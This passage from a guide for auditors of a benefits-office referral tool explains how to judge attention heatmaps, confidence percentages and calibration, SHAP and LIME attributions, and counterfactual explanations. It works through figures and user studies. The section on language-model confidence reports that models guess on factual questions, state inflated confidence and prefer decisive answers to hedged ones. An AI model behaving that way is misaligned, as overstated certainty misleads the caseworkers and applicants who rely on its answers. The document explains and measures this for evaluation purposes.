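Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention weights are an explanation depends on what "explanation" means. A plausible explanation makes sense to its reader, and the existence of another heatmap does not refute it. They advise caution to anyone looking for a single faithful explanation in the weights. They also found Jain and Wallace's correlation results convincing, so the two papers disagree less about the evidence than their titles suggest.

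A caseworker who has to tell an applicant why the tool referred them needs a faithful explanation. A heatmap that shades "rent" darkest would look plausible for almost any housing file, whether or not the tool relied on that word.

Later work did not settle the general question. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) cites a 2022 review arguing that the answer depends heavily on the task. The 2025 survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* calls attempts to end the debate inconclusive.

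### Including the size of the values

The 2019 experiments did not cover the kind of attention that transformers use between the words of a text. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues studied it in BERT, an early transformer, in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020). To address the problem that "rent" illustrates in the worked example, they multiplied each token's weight by its transformed value vector and measured the length of the result. In the example, this gives 0 for "rent", 0.73 for "late" and 0.09 for "paid".

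The separator token that follows each passage in BERT's input often gets a very large attention weight. On 992 text samples from Wikipedia, Kobayashi and colleagues found that the separator's vectors tended to be short where its weights were high (a correlation of −0.69), so it contributed little. For ordinary words, the correlation was −0.06, so the weight was almost no guide to the length of the vector it multiplies. BERT also reduces the contribution of common words through their vectors. Rarer words tended to have longer vectors (a correlation of 0.75), but rarity had almost no relation to weight.

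This measure is more accurate than the weight alone, but its scope is narrower than that of the 2019 dispute. It describes how much information one attention step collects from each token, which is not enough to explain why the model recommended a check. The measure is also a length, which can't be negative, so "paid" gets a positive 0.09 even though it lowered the output.

### Attention in large models

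A large model produces many heatmaps for a single text, because each layer contains several attention units, called heads, and every head computes its own weights. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers with 12 heads each, according to *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026), which makes 144 heatmaps. A LLaMA model with 3.2 billion parameters, small by current standards, has 28 layers of 24 heads, or 672 heatmaps. A provider that shows the caseworker a single heatmap has either selected one head or averaged several, and should state which in the instructions for use.

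Attention weights are also harder to interpret in later layers. After the first layer, the vector at the position of "rent" contains information from other parts of the letter, so dark shading on "rent" in the last layer may reflect the letterhead. Jain and Wallace suspected that similar mixing explained the weak correlations in their recurrent networks.

Much of the weight also lands on tokens with little meaning, known as attention sinks. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports them across many kinds of model, usually at the first token or at punctuation and other separators. A common hypothesis is that a head's weights have to add up to 1, so the head must put weight somewhere even when no token is relevant. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) traces this hypothesis to earlier work on language models. The results in *Garbage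 Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) fit it. In the deeper layers, switching off a single head tended to affect the model's accuracy least when that head attended mostly to the start of the text.

*Contribution Weights* (2026) also finds that the first token attracts a lot of attention but contributes very little to the output. In its tests on several models, a measure that accounts for the values identified the important tokens better than attention did. But it disputes that sinks are passive, with evidence that they suppress weak information from other tokens. If so, a designer cannot assume that a sink is safe to ignore.

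A designer can remove the sinks from the display, which is necessary for any visualisation according to the translation study. This makes the display easier to read but can exaggerate the weights of the remaining words. Suppose the start token has a weight of 0.90, "rent" has 0.04 and the other words share 0.06. If the designer removes the start token and rescales the other weights to add up to 1, the caseworker sees a weight of 0.40 for "rent", ten times the weight the model gave it.

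The office may not be able to get attention weights. The GPT-2 and LLaMA models in these experiments are open, so anyone can download them and record their attention weights. A town that rents a model through a commercial service receives only what the service returns. Before accepting a heatmap as evidence, its auditor should check the technical documentation to see whether the service supplies attention weights. If it does not, the shading must come from another method or another model, and the provider has to explain which.

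### What happened when people used heatmaps

Some developers still recommend heatmaps to professionals. *An advanced hybrid deep learning framework for high-precision brain tumor detection*, for example, presents attention maps as a way for doctors to verify and trust a model's reading of a scan. Experiments with users give this idea limited support.

Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, asked 480 crowd workers to tell genuine hotel reviews from invented ones. Each person judged 20 reviews, with up to ten words highlighted in each, and did not see the model's prediction. The highlights came from BERT's attention weights, from the attribution method LIME applied to BERT, or from a simple linear model. People did worst with the attention highlights and best with those from the linear model, although BERT was more accurate than the linear model (90.9% against 86.3%).

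This is probably partly because attention weights are never negative, so they don't show which way each word counts. LIME and the linear model do, so the researchers could colour words green for genuine and red for invented. For attention weights they could use only shades of blue. In an experiment with another 480 people, the researchers used only the linear model and varied the colours. Shades of blue gave no detectable benefit over no highlights, while red and green raised accuracy from about 60% to about 70%. A heatmap of the applicant's letter has the same defect, because it doesn't show whether a dark word counted for or against a check.

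Professionals who know their field don't seem to find attention much more useful. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) had five medical experts each sort 200 research articles by type of study. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average ratings for the highlighted words stayed below 3 in the reported comparisons. Background shading scored 2.58 for systematic reviews, and bars under the words scored 1.75. The experts rated the model's predicted probability above 4. The sample is small, and the ratings measure what the experts found helpful, which may differ from what improved their decisions.

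A heatmap can also make a wrong answer look right. In *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (2021), people predicted whether a model would correctly answer a question about a picture. They were right 57.18% of the time without attention maps and 56.87% with them, compared with 50% for guessing. The difficult cases included those where the map highlighted the relevant part of the picture but the model still answered wrongly. A caseworker could face a similar difficulty if a model highlighted the relevant word "rent" but made a mistaken referral.

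Two studies are more favourable, but neither tested attention alone. *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (Alipour, Schulze and colleagues, 2020) found that explanations helped people predict whether a similar system would be right, especially when it was wrong. The study combined several explanations, so the benefit may not have come from attention. *Legal Judgment Prediction with Multi-Stage Case Representation Learning in the Real Court Setting* (2021) combined attention-based highlights of court debates with predicted facts. Most participants thought the tool helped them find key information faster. A heatmap is better suited to finding a passage than to explaining a prediction, which is a more demanding task.

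Even a perfectly faithful heatmap would be hard to read correctly. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022) reports that word length, sentence length and repeated exposure all changed how important crowd workers thought a shaded word was. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, found that the shading of adjacent words also affects how important a word seems. Designers can correct for some of these effects, as the 2022 study did for word length and repeated exposure, but that study recommends testing each display with its intended audience first.

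### What a heatmap of the letter tells the caseworker

At best, the heatmap shows where certain heads in certain layers put their weight. The caseworker can use it to find passages that may be worth rereading, such as a sentence about rent that is shaded dark. This could save time with a ten-page letter, as long as the caseworker still reads the pale parts.

The heatmap does not show whether "rent" pushed the score up or down, or whether it had any effect. It also cannot show that the problem was a mismatch between the rents in the letter and the form, because both numbers could be just as dark if they matched. It does not show what would bring the score under the office's 30% threshold either. An engineer could learn more by correcting one of the figures, running the application again and seeing whether the score changes.

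An auditor can ask caseworkers what it means when the heatmap shades the word "rent" dark. The correct answer is that the model gave that position a lot of weight at some stage, for reasons the heatmap does not show. The answer "the rent caused the referral" is wrong, or at least unproven. Even a caseworker who answers correctly doesn't know whether to pay, refer or ask for a document, so the heatmap is not an actionable explanation.

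The heatmap is no better as a basis for the letter to the applicant. *Neural Legal Judgment Prediction in English* (2019), which used attention in models that predict court decisions, describes the attention scores as "far from being justifications that legal practitioners could trust". A provider could still offer the heatmap as a reading aid, as long as the screen does not label it "reasons".

### What engineers can do with attention

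Engineers don't have to take any single attention heatmap at face value, because they can compare attention across thousands of texts and test what they find. *Dynamic Attention-Guided Context Decoding for Mitigating Context Faithfulness Hallucinations* (2025) describes a simple classifier, trained on the attention values of all heads, that detects whether a language model has used the documents supplied to it. The ten most informative heads were enough for over 95% accuracy. This method works without anyone interpreting the weights, as long as they predict something the engineers can check.

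Attention can also be a low-compute input to other measures. Lan, Xu and colleagues (*Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, 2025) built an importance score from the tokens that consistently receive the most attention across layers. They report faithfulness comparable to that of more complex methods, with 22% less graphics memory and 30% less delay.

Attention weights can suggest where to look when debugging a model. *Robustness is Important* (2025) investigated why a language model's numerical predictions changed with the order of the examples in its input. It found that the model's attention was uneven across positions, and treats this as a plausible but unproven explanation. To test such an explanation, an engineer has to change the model's attention and see whether its behaviour changes too. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*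 first confirmed that its intervention had shifted attention, by 16% to 24%, and then checked whether the model's behaviour changed in the predicted direction.

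## Judging logits and confidence indicators

The "69%" on the caseworker's screen is easier to trace than a heatmap, because one formula produces it from two numbers. It is also easier to act on, because the caseworker can compare it with the office's threshold. But the formula does not guarantee that 69 out of 100 such applications need a check. The office can find out the actual share only from its own past cases.

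### From logits to a percentage

The tool's last layer produces one logit for each possible answer, here 2.0 for "refer" and 1.2 for "pay". Softmax, which also produces attention weights, converts the logits into probabilities. For an answer i with logit zᵢ:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here exp(z) means e raised to the power z, and the sum runs over all possible answers. For "refer" this gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 3.32) = 0.69.

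If the model had produced 7.0 and 6.2, each 5 higher, the calculation would be 1,096.6 / (1,096.6 + 492.7), which is again 0.69. Adding 5 multiplies every term by the same factor, about 148, and the factor cancels out. Only the gap between the logits matters, and any two logits 0.8 apart give 69% and 31%. A caseworker who sees only "refer: 2.0" therefore can't tell what probability the model gave to referral.

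The percentages also depend on the list of answers. If the provider added a third answer, "ask for a document", with a logit of 1.8, "refer" would drop to 44% even though nothing in the file had changed. The percentages add up to 100% even for an application unlike anything in the training data.

### Comparing the percentage with past cases

Suppose the town's auditor pulls 100 past applications that scored near 69% for "refer" and 100 that scored near 40%. All 200 were above the 30% threshold, so the office checked them. An application counts as irregular if the check found something to correct, even an honest mistake.

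| Displayed score | Irregular after the check | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 69% | 52 of 100 | 17 points |
| 40% | 22 of 100 | 18 points |

The tool is poorly calibrated, because it overstates the chance of an irregularity in both groups. Expected calibration error (ECE) combines such gaps into one number. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, give the standard formula, which sorts N cases into groups by confidence:

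ECE = Σ (cases in group / N) × |average confidence − share correct|

Each group here holds half the cases, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.17 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.175, or 17.5 percentage points.

Researchers usually calculate ECE for the answer the model ranks highest. When the model gives "refer" 40%, its top answer is "pay" at 60%. "Pay" was right in 78 of 100 such cases, so the gap is still 18 points. By this count, the model is overconfident in one group and underconfident in the other. The ECE is the same because, as Steyvers and colleagues point out, it ignores the direction of the errors. The auditor therefore needs the table as well as the ECE.

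The number of cases also affects precision. With 100 per group, the 95% confidence intervals run from about 42% to 62% for the higher-scoring group and from 15% to 31% for the other. The office has no outcomes for applications that scored under 30% unless it checks a random sample of them.

A score can be well calibrated and still not help anyone choose which files to check. A tool that gave every application the office's average rate of irregularity, for example, would have an ECE of zero. The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well a score separates irregular applications from regular ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen irregular application has a higher score than a randomly chosen regular one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For the 200 applications above, the AUC is about 0.66, counting ties as half.

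### Where the 30% threshold comes from

The office can derive its threshold from how serious it considers each of its two possible mistakes. Suppose it rates the harm of a missed irregularity at 7, a needless check at 3, and a correct decision at 0. If p is the chance of an irregularity, the expected harm is 7p for paying without a check and 3(1 − p) for referring. Referring has the lower expected harm when 7p is greater than 3(1 − p), that is, when p is above 0.30.

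| Chance of an irregularity | Cost of paying | Cost of referring | Cheaper action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69% (displayed) | 4.83 | 0.93 | Refer |
| 52% (observed) | 3.64 | 1.44 | Refer |
| 40% (displayed) | 2.80 | 1.80 | Refer |
| 22% (observed) | 1.54 | 2.34 | Pay |

Correcting 69% to 52% leaves the action unchanged, but correcting 40% to 22% reverses it, so the office has been checking these latter applicants when paying them would have cost less. Because the confidence interval for this group reaches 31%, the auditor might ask for more cases before the office changes its practice.

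The threshold works as intended only if the scores are calibrated and the harms are rated sensibly. Rating the harms is a policy decision, because the applicant bears much of the harm of a needless check. If the town gave more weight to the six-week delay in payment and rated a needless check at 5, the threshold would rise to 5/12, or about 42%.

### Correcting the percentages

Temperature scaling is a common correction for poor calibration. The provider divides every logit by a number T, the temperature, before applying softmax. A T above 1 brings the probabilities closer together and a T below 1 spreads them apart, but the ranking of the answers stays the same. The provider chooses the T that best fits cases with known outcomes that it kept out of training. The same division also controls how varied a language model's generated text is.

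The method suits models whose confidence scores are too high whichever answer they give, which is not the benefits tool's problem. Lowering 69% to 52% would take a temperature of 10, which shrinks the gap between the logits from 0.8 to 0.08. But the same temperature would raise 40% to 49%, further from the observed 22%. It would also send nearly every application for a check, since only those with an original score below about 0.02% would stay under the threshold.

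The tool's scores are too high in both groups, so subtracting a constant from the "refer" logit works better. Subtracting 0.79 turns 69% into 50% and 40% into 23%, both close to the observed shares. The applicant who scored 35% would get about 20% and be paid. The office could get the same decisions by raising the threshold to about 49% instead, but the screen would still show inflated scores.

When a provider says it has "calibrated" the tool, the auditor therefore needs to ask for the calibration method and a table of scores against outcomes before and after the correction. The table should use different cases from those the provider used to choose the correction.

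### When the cases change

Calibration describes a model on a particular set of cases, so it can fail even if the model doesn't change. Suppose the town redesigns its form so that applicants no longer mistype their rent. Irregularities become rarer, but the model still scores new applications as it learned to score the old ones, so its percentages become too high.

Amsterdam's Smart Check shows how large the effect can be. Its training data contained a far higher share of cases worth investigating than the city's caseworkers had flagged. As a rough calculation, suppose that half the training cases were worth investigating, that the caseworkers' 7% was the true rate in practice, and that the two sets of applications were otherwise alike. A score of 0.56, the city's threshold, means odds of 1.27 to 1 in the training data. Adjusting for the lower rate multiplies those odds by 7/93, which leaves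 a probability of about 9%.

The office therefore has to repeat the comparison with past cases regularly, and after any change to the rules, the form or the model. A calibration result without a date and a description of the cases is weak evidence about calibration on current cases.

### Confidence in language models

The provider might replace the classifier with a language model that reads the letter and writes its advice as a sentence. The model still uses logits and softmax, but it computes a logit for every token, or piece of text, in its vocabulary. The resulting probabilities are about which token comes next, not whether the advice is true.

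For example, *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) reports that GPT-4o may answer 7 over 60% of the time when asked for a random number between 1 and 10. This frequency reflects a bias in the model, since 7 is no more correct than any other number.

Differences in wording can also make a fact look less certain than the model's probabilities imply. "The rent is 640 euros" and "€640 a month" state the same fact, but the model divides its probability between them, so each wording has a lower probability than the fact itself. An answer can also look too certain if the model writes out its reasoning first. After the words "the two rents differ, so the office should", the token "refer" may have a probability near 1 even if the model misread the letter.

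For multiple-choice questions, Steyvers and colleagues avoided the wording problem by restricting models to the letters A to D and comparing the probabilities of those four tokens. For trivia questions with short answers, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true". These probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUCs of about 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 on multiple-choice questions and 0.78 for a small version of GPT-4o on trivia.

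These are old models, but a more recent review, *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), found a similar range, with AUCs mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions across several methods and models. In its example of the practical effect, a model that withheld doubtful answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5% would have to discard over half of its valid answers.

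**Sampling several answers** can measure uncertainty about meaning instead of wording. In semantic entropy, a 2024 method by Farquhar and colleagues, software runs the same question through the model several times with some randomness and groups the answers that mean the same thing. It calculates the entropy, −Σ p ln p, where p is each group's share of the answers. If seven of ten answers put the rent at 640 euros, two put it at 460 and one is that the letter gives no rent, the entropy is 0.80. If all ten agree, it is 0. The method detects answers that vary between attempts, but the entropy is also 0 when the model misreads the letter the same way every time.

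As with attention weights, an office that rents a model gets only the token probabilities that the service returns. Steyvers and colleagues could read the five most likely tokens and their probabilities through the interfaces for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, but the interfaces for later models may not return them. The auditor should ask for a logged response from the exact model version the office uses. If it contains no token probabilities, the confidence percentage on the screen must come from repeated sampling, a separate model or the language model's own statement.

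A provider can ask the model to state how confident it is, but the answer is often unreliable. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which models reported an average confidence of 94%, regardless of the quality of their explanations. It also cites 2025 findings that models favour decisive answers over hedged ones, and that they are less likely to explain probabilities when a situation is more severe or the user sounds anxious. A caseworker in a benefits office most needs to know about the model's uncertainty in those situations.

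Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, collected hedging phrases such as "probably" and "might", along with people's ratings of how much confidence each one expresses. They used these ratings to score models' answers and found that most models hedged unreliably, but that carefully designed prompts made the hedges competitive with other confidence measures. Such results are specific to the prompt and model, so the office would have to compare the phrases with outcomes, as it does with percentages.

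### How often leading models guess

A language model can also decline to answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, measures how often models guess instead. The original test, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law and health. In the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it answered partially or refused to answer.

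Artificial Analysis published the figures below in two articles, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026).

| Model and effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum) | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (maximum) | 55% |
| GPT-6 Astra (maximum) | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum) | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 11% |
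| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 4% |

A hallucination rate of 59% means that the model gave wrong answers to 59% of the questions it didn't get right, not to 59% of all questions. The most accurate model on the test, Claude Fable 5.2, gets 79% of questions right and has a net score of 67, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. It therefore gets about 12% wrong, and its hallucination rate is 12 out of 21, or about 57%. Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort gets 58% right and only about 5% wrong. Per 100 questions, Claude Fable 5.2 gives about 21 more right answers and about 7 more wrong ones. Gemini 4 Carbon is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about three times as much harm as a right answer does good.

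The test measures recall of facts, so it cannot predict how often a model will misread an applicant's letter. It does show that a confident answer from a leading model may be a guess, and that models differ greatly in how often this happens. Results can also vary with a model's settings. Artificial Analysis lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 4% with medium effort and 11% with high effort.

Another of the company's tests, the Artificial Analysis Decision Index, is closer to the office's task. It covers models that make decisions about documents such as résumés and invoices, and one part checks whether a decision stays the same when the options are reordered or reworded. An auditor could run the same check with "pay" and "refer". If a model's answer depends on which option comes first, its confidence figure has no sound basis.

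*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* argues that tests derived from ECE miss many failures, particularly in agents, which are systems that carry out a task in several steps. An agent must repeatedly decide whether to act, look for more evidence or ask for help. If the benefits tool could request documents by itself, a single confidence percentage at the end would not show whether it had been right to stop requesting them.

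### How people read confidence

Showing a well-calibrated confidence score can help people decide when to trust a model. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), 72 crowd workers used eight facts, such as age and occupation, to predict whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. After 20 practice rounds, each worker judged 40 people, split equally across five levels of model confidence. Half the workers saw a message that the model was correct "N times out of 10" for similar individuals.

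Without the message, workers chose the model's prediction over their own about equally often at every confidence level. With it, they chose the model's prediction much more often when its confidence was above 80%, but their final predictions were no more accurate. Workers alone were right 65% of the time and the model 75%. The model was also more accurate than the workers on the cases where it was unsure, so knowing when to doubt it did not help them. A caseworker can get more information by phoning the applicant or asking for the lease, so the message might be more useful in the benefits office, but the experiment did not test this.

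Zhang and colleagues then showed nine other people a feature attribution chart instead of the confidence message. They chose the model's prediction about equally often at every confidence level, as did workers given no extra information, and their accuracy did not improve. Nine people are too few to settle how attribution compares with confidence.

The benefit also depends on whether the score matches the model's reliability. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) found in experiments that when scores understated the model's reliability, people rejected correct advice, so using the model improved their accuracy less.

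Readers of a language model's output often see only the text, and they are poor at judging from it whether an answer is right. Steyvers and colleagues had 301 people estimate the chance that answers were correct. When people read the models' ordinary explanations, they generally overestimated accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. Their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of only 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal probabilities. The internal probabilities therefore contained information about likely errors that the explanations did not convey.

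The researchers also varied the wording and length of the explanations. People trusted answers that began "I am sure" most, "I am somewhat sure" less, and "I am not sure" least. Longer explanations also raised trust but did not help people spot wrong answers. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that overconfident wording also misleads people in other languages.

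When Steyvers and colleagues selected responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, people estimated more accurately how likely the model was to be right and were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Most participants lacked specialist knowledge, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. Like Zhang's crowd workers, they could recognise a doubtful answer but had no way to find a better one.

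People also disagree about what a percentage means. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users aged 16 to 29. Some took the number to mean the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already double-checked, so there was no need to check again. Several switched between interpretations during the interview. Even so, most preferred a percentage to a label such as "high confidence" because it seemed more exact.

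A high certainty figure can also make people more confident in their own decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated that confidence at about 5.9 on a seven-point scale when the AI's certainty was high and about 5.6 when it was low. The type of explanation made no difference. The effect is small, but a caseworker who feels surer because of an inflated 69% has less reason to phone the applicant.

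### Choosing a display

The benefits office could present the same result in four ways. Each one requires some preparation.

| Display | On the caseworker's screen | What the office needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "Refer, 52%" | A calibrated score and a sentence on what the number estimates |
| Band | "Medium chance of an irregularity" | Bands whose limits match the office's threshold |
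| Frequency | "About 52 in 100 cases like this needed a correction" | Recent outcomes for applications with similar scores |
| Abstention | "No advice: please assess this file yourself" | A rule for withholding advice, and staff time for those files |

Percentages are precise and popular, but the interviews show that people easily misread them. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) recommends numbers where people expect statistical information, and otherwise suggests expressing confidence in familiar terms. For example, a caseworker who handles money and dates all day may not be used to probabilities.

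**Bands** are quick to read, and some of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed thought labels were enough for simple questions. However, people vary widely in how they interpret phrases such as "very confident". A band can also hide the threshold for a check. If the office labels everything below 50% "low", the screen shows an applicant at a calibrated 35% as low-risk even though they still get a check. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* suggests expressing confidence as an action where possible, so a band could read "phone the applicant before deciding".

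**Frequencies** have the most direct support, from an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, although they did not compare this wording with a plain percentage. They calculated "N times out of 10" from the model's own probability after checking that it was well calibrated. If the benefits office did the same with its uncorrected scores, it would tell caseworkers "69 in 100" when the true figure was 52, so it should use the observed count instead. It should also explain that "cases like this" means applications with a similar score, not applicants in similar circumstances.

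The choice between these three may matter less than designers expect. Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 people a chatbot answer with a confidence label, a percentage, a more prominent bubble, sources, sources with hedged wording, or nothing extra. The indicators slightly changed how people perceived the chatbot, but this effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. However, the experiment measured perceptions of one answer, whereas a caseworker who uses the tool every day has time to learn what a display means.

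**Abstention** affects users differently depending on how expert they feel. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues gave 455 people eight personal finance decisions. For some people, the AI withheld its advice on two decisions, chosen at random. The researchers then measured how often people accepted advice on the last two decisions.

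Among the 30% who rated their own financial skills highest, acceptance of advice was 53.3% with the AI that sometimes abstained and 38.2% with the one that always advised. They also found the selective AI less tiring to use. Among the others, acceptance was 68.1% with the selective AI and 73.4% with the other, a difference that could be due to chance. Experienced caseworkers may therefore be more willing to accept advice from a tool that sometimes withholds it. But all the advice in the experiment was correct, so the results cannot show whether abstention helps people reject wrong advice.

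Abstention also means more work, because a tool that is poor at separating right answers from wrong ones has to withhold many correct ones. Abstention is useful only if caseworkers feel free to be uncertain themselves. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people with AI advice were less willing to suspend judgement, even when the advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate. The benefits office should therefore keep "hold the file and ask for a document" as easy to select as "pay" and "refer".

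For most files, the evidence supports showing an observed frequency next to the office's rule: "About 52 in 100 applications with this score needed a correction. The office checks applications when the figure is above 30 in 100." The caseworker can then see how far to trust the advice and why the office refers the application, but not which part to look at or what to ask the applicant for.

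## Judging feature attributions and counterfactual explanations

Feature attributions show which parts of a file raised the score, while counterfactual explanations show what changes would lower it. Problems arise when a caseworker uses an attribution to work out what would lower the score, which is a natural thing to try because the numbers in the attribution add up to the score.

### How SHAP divides up a score

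Suppose another application also scores 0.69 for "refer". The bank account on the form differs from the one in the letter, and a payslip is missing. An engineer runs the model on all four combinations of these two warning signs and leaves the rest of the file unchanged.

| Warning signs in the file | Refer score | Office's action at the 30% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 | Pay |
| Account mismatch only | 0.25 | Pay |
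| Missing payslip only | 0.10 | Pay |
| Both | 0.69 | Refer |

A missing payslip makes no difference by itself, but it adds 0.44 when the accounts also differ. Because the two signs interact in this way, any method that gives each sign a single number needs a rule for splitting their joint effect.

SHAP splits it with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes Shapley values as the de facto standard for feature attribution. The value for a feature j is:

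φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

Here d is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out j. |S| is the number of features in S, and an exclamation mark means a factorial (3! = 3 × 2 × 1). v(S) is the model's score when the features in S have the applicant's values and the others have values from a reference file, or the average of that score over many reference files. In effect, SHAP adds the features one at a time in every possible order and averages how much the score rises when j joins.

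Two signs can be added in two orders, each with a weight of one half. The mismatch adds 0.15 if it comes first (from 0.10 to 0.25) and 0.59 if it comes second (from 0.10 to 0.69), so its SHAP value is 0.37. The missing payslip adds 0 if it comes first and 0.44 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is 0.22. The two values and the starting score of 0.10 add up to 0.69.

The caseworker sees "missing payslip: +0.22" and wonders whether to ask for the document. Subtracting 0.22 from 0.69 leaves 0.47, well above the threshold, so the request looks pointless and the caseworker refers the file. But the payslip would bring the score down to 0.25, and the office would pay. For the mismatch, subtraction gives 0.32, which is still a referral, but correcting the account number would bring the score down to 0.10.

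The SHAP calculation is correct. The 0.22 is an average over two situations, including one in which the accounts match, but this applicant's accounts don't match.

The result also depends on the reference file, which here had neither warning sign. If the provider compared the applicant with a self-employed person who has no payslip either, SHAP would give 0.59 to the mismatch and 0 to the payslip. The caseworker would conclude that the payslip doesn't matter, although supplying it would still lead to payment. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, identify five such choices behind attribution methods, including how to define an absent feature and what to compare the case with. They argue that an attribution has meaning only relative to those choices, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. A figure such as "+0.22" is not fully defined unless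 the provider names the reference.

### LIME and counterfactuals

LIME makes many altered copies of a file, runs the model on each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The fit depends more on copies that resemble the original. The weights in the sum are the explanation.

In the payslip example, a version of LIME that weighted all four combinations equally would give 0.37 to the mismatch and 0.22 to the payslip, the same as SHAP. If it used only the original file and the two copies with one sign removed, it would give 0.59 and 0.44. Subtracting either number from the file's score gives the right score for correcting that problem alone, but subtracting both gives −0.34, which is not a possible score. The caseworker could see either pair, depending on how much weight the provider set LIME to give to copies that differ more from the original file, and the screen is unlikely to show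 that setting.

A counterfactual explanation avoids the arithmetic by describing a change to the file that would have led to a different result, such as "With the payslip, the score would have been 25% and the office would have paid." Software searches for the change, and an assessor can confirm its effect by running the model once more on the changed file.

The search for counterfactuals has to use the office's 30% threshold, not the model's 50%. It usually finds more than one. Here, either sending the payslip or correcting the account number would work, and an applicant who has lost the payslip needs to know about the second option.

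Dhar and colleagues matched counterfactuals to operators, but some professionals prefer attributions. *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025) turned the output of LIME and of counterfactual methods into short, plain-language arguments. Medical users rated the attribution-based arguments as significantly more plausible and comprehensible than the counterfactual-based ones. But a caseworker might also find an attribution such as "+0.22" comprehensible and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

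### Three misreadings of a counterfactual

A correct counterfactual can mislead too. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, describe a 32-year-old who earns 50,000 dollars a year, has 4,000 dollars in the bank and has just been refused a loan. The bank tells her that a balance of 14,000 dollars would have changed the result. She plans to save 5,000 dollars a year and reapply at 34. The plan seems sensible, but a counterfactual describes one hypothetical applicant, and people tend to read three further promises into it:

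- **More is at least as good.** She assumes that a balance of 15,000 dollars, or a higher income as well, would also succeed.
- **The advice survives other changes.** She will be two years older when she reapplies, and she assumes this won't matter.
- **Similar people need similar changes.** She assumes that other applicants in their early thirties with about her income and savings would also get the loan by saving roughly 10,000 dollars more.

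All three hold if the line between approval and refusal is simple. They can fail if it is jagged, as it often is in a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, each of which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. Günther and colleagues plotted the boundary of a random forest trained to predict income from US survey data. One counterfactual recommended longer working hours but no longer changed the prediction if the person's hours rose further. The applicant can't tell from the counterfactual which kind of model the bank uses.

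Their remedy is an explanation card, which the provider attaches to the explanation to state how far it holds. They built one for a decision tree trained on German credit data. The card tells the applicant that the system refused the loan for lack of savings, and suggests opening a savings account with 100 Deutschmarks. It then sets out the limits:

- The advice holds for any savings above 100 marks, as long as the applicant does not open a checking account.
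- Housing and other loans make no difference.
- A change of job or in the number of dependants may alter the decision.
- Applicants under 26.5 years old with no checking account and less than 100 marks in savings get the same refusal and the same advice.

No applicant would guess the condition about the checking account, and opening a checking account is ordinary in the months before reapplying. A second card, for a model that predicts income, recommends a master's degree and 32 working hours a week, but its guarantee ends if the person's education goes beyond a master's.

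The provider can read these limits directly from a decision tree, because the questions leading to each result define a box of cases that all get that result. Other kinds of model need a separate search for such a box, which may be tiny. In that case the counterfactual is of little practical use, which a card would show but the counterfactual alone would not.

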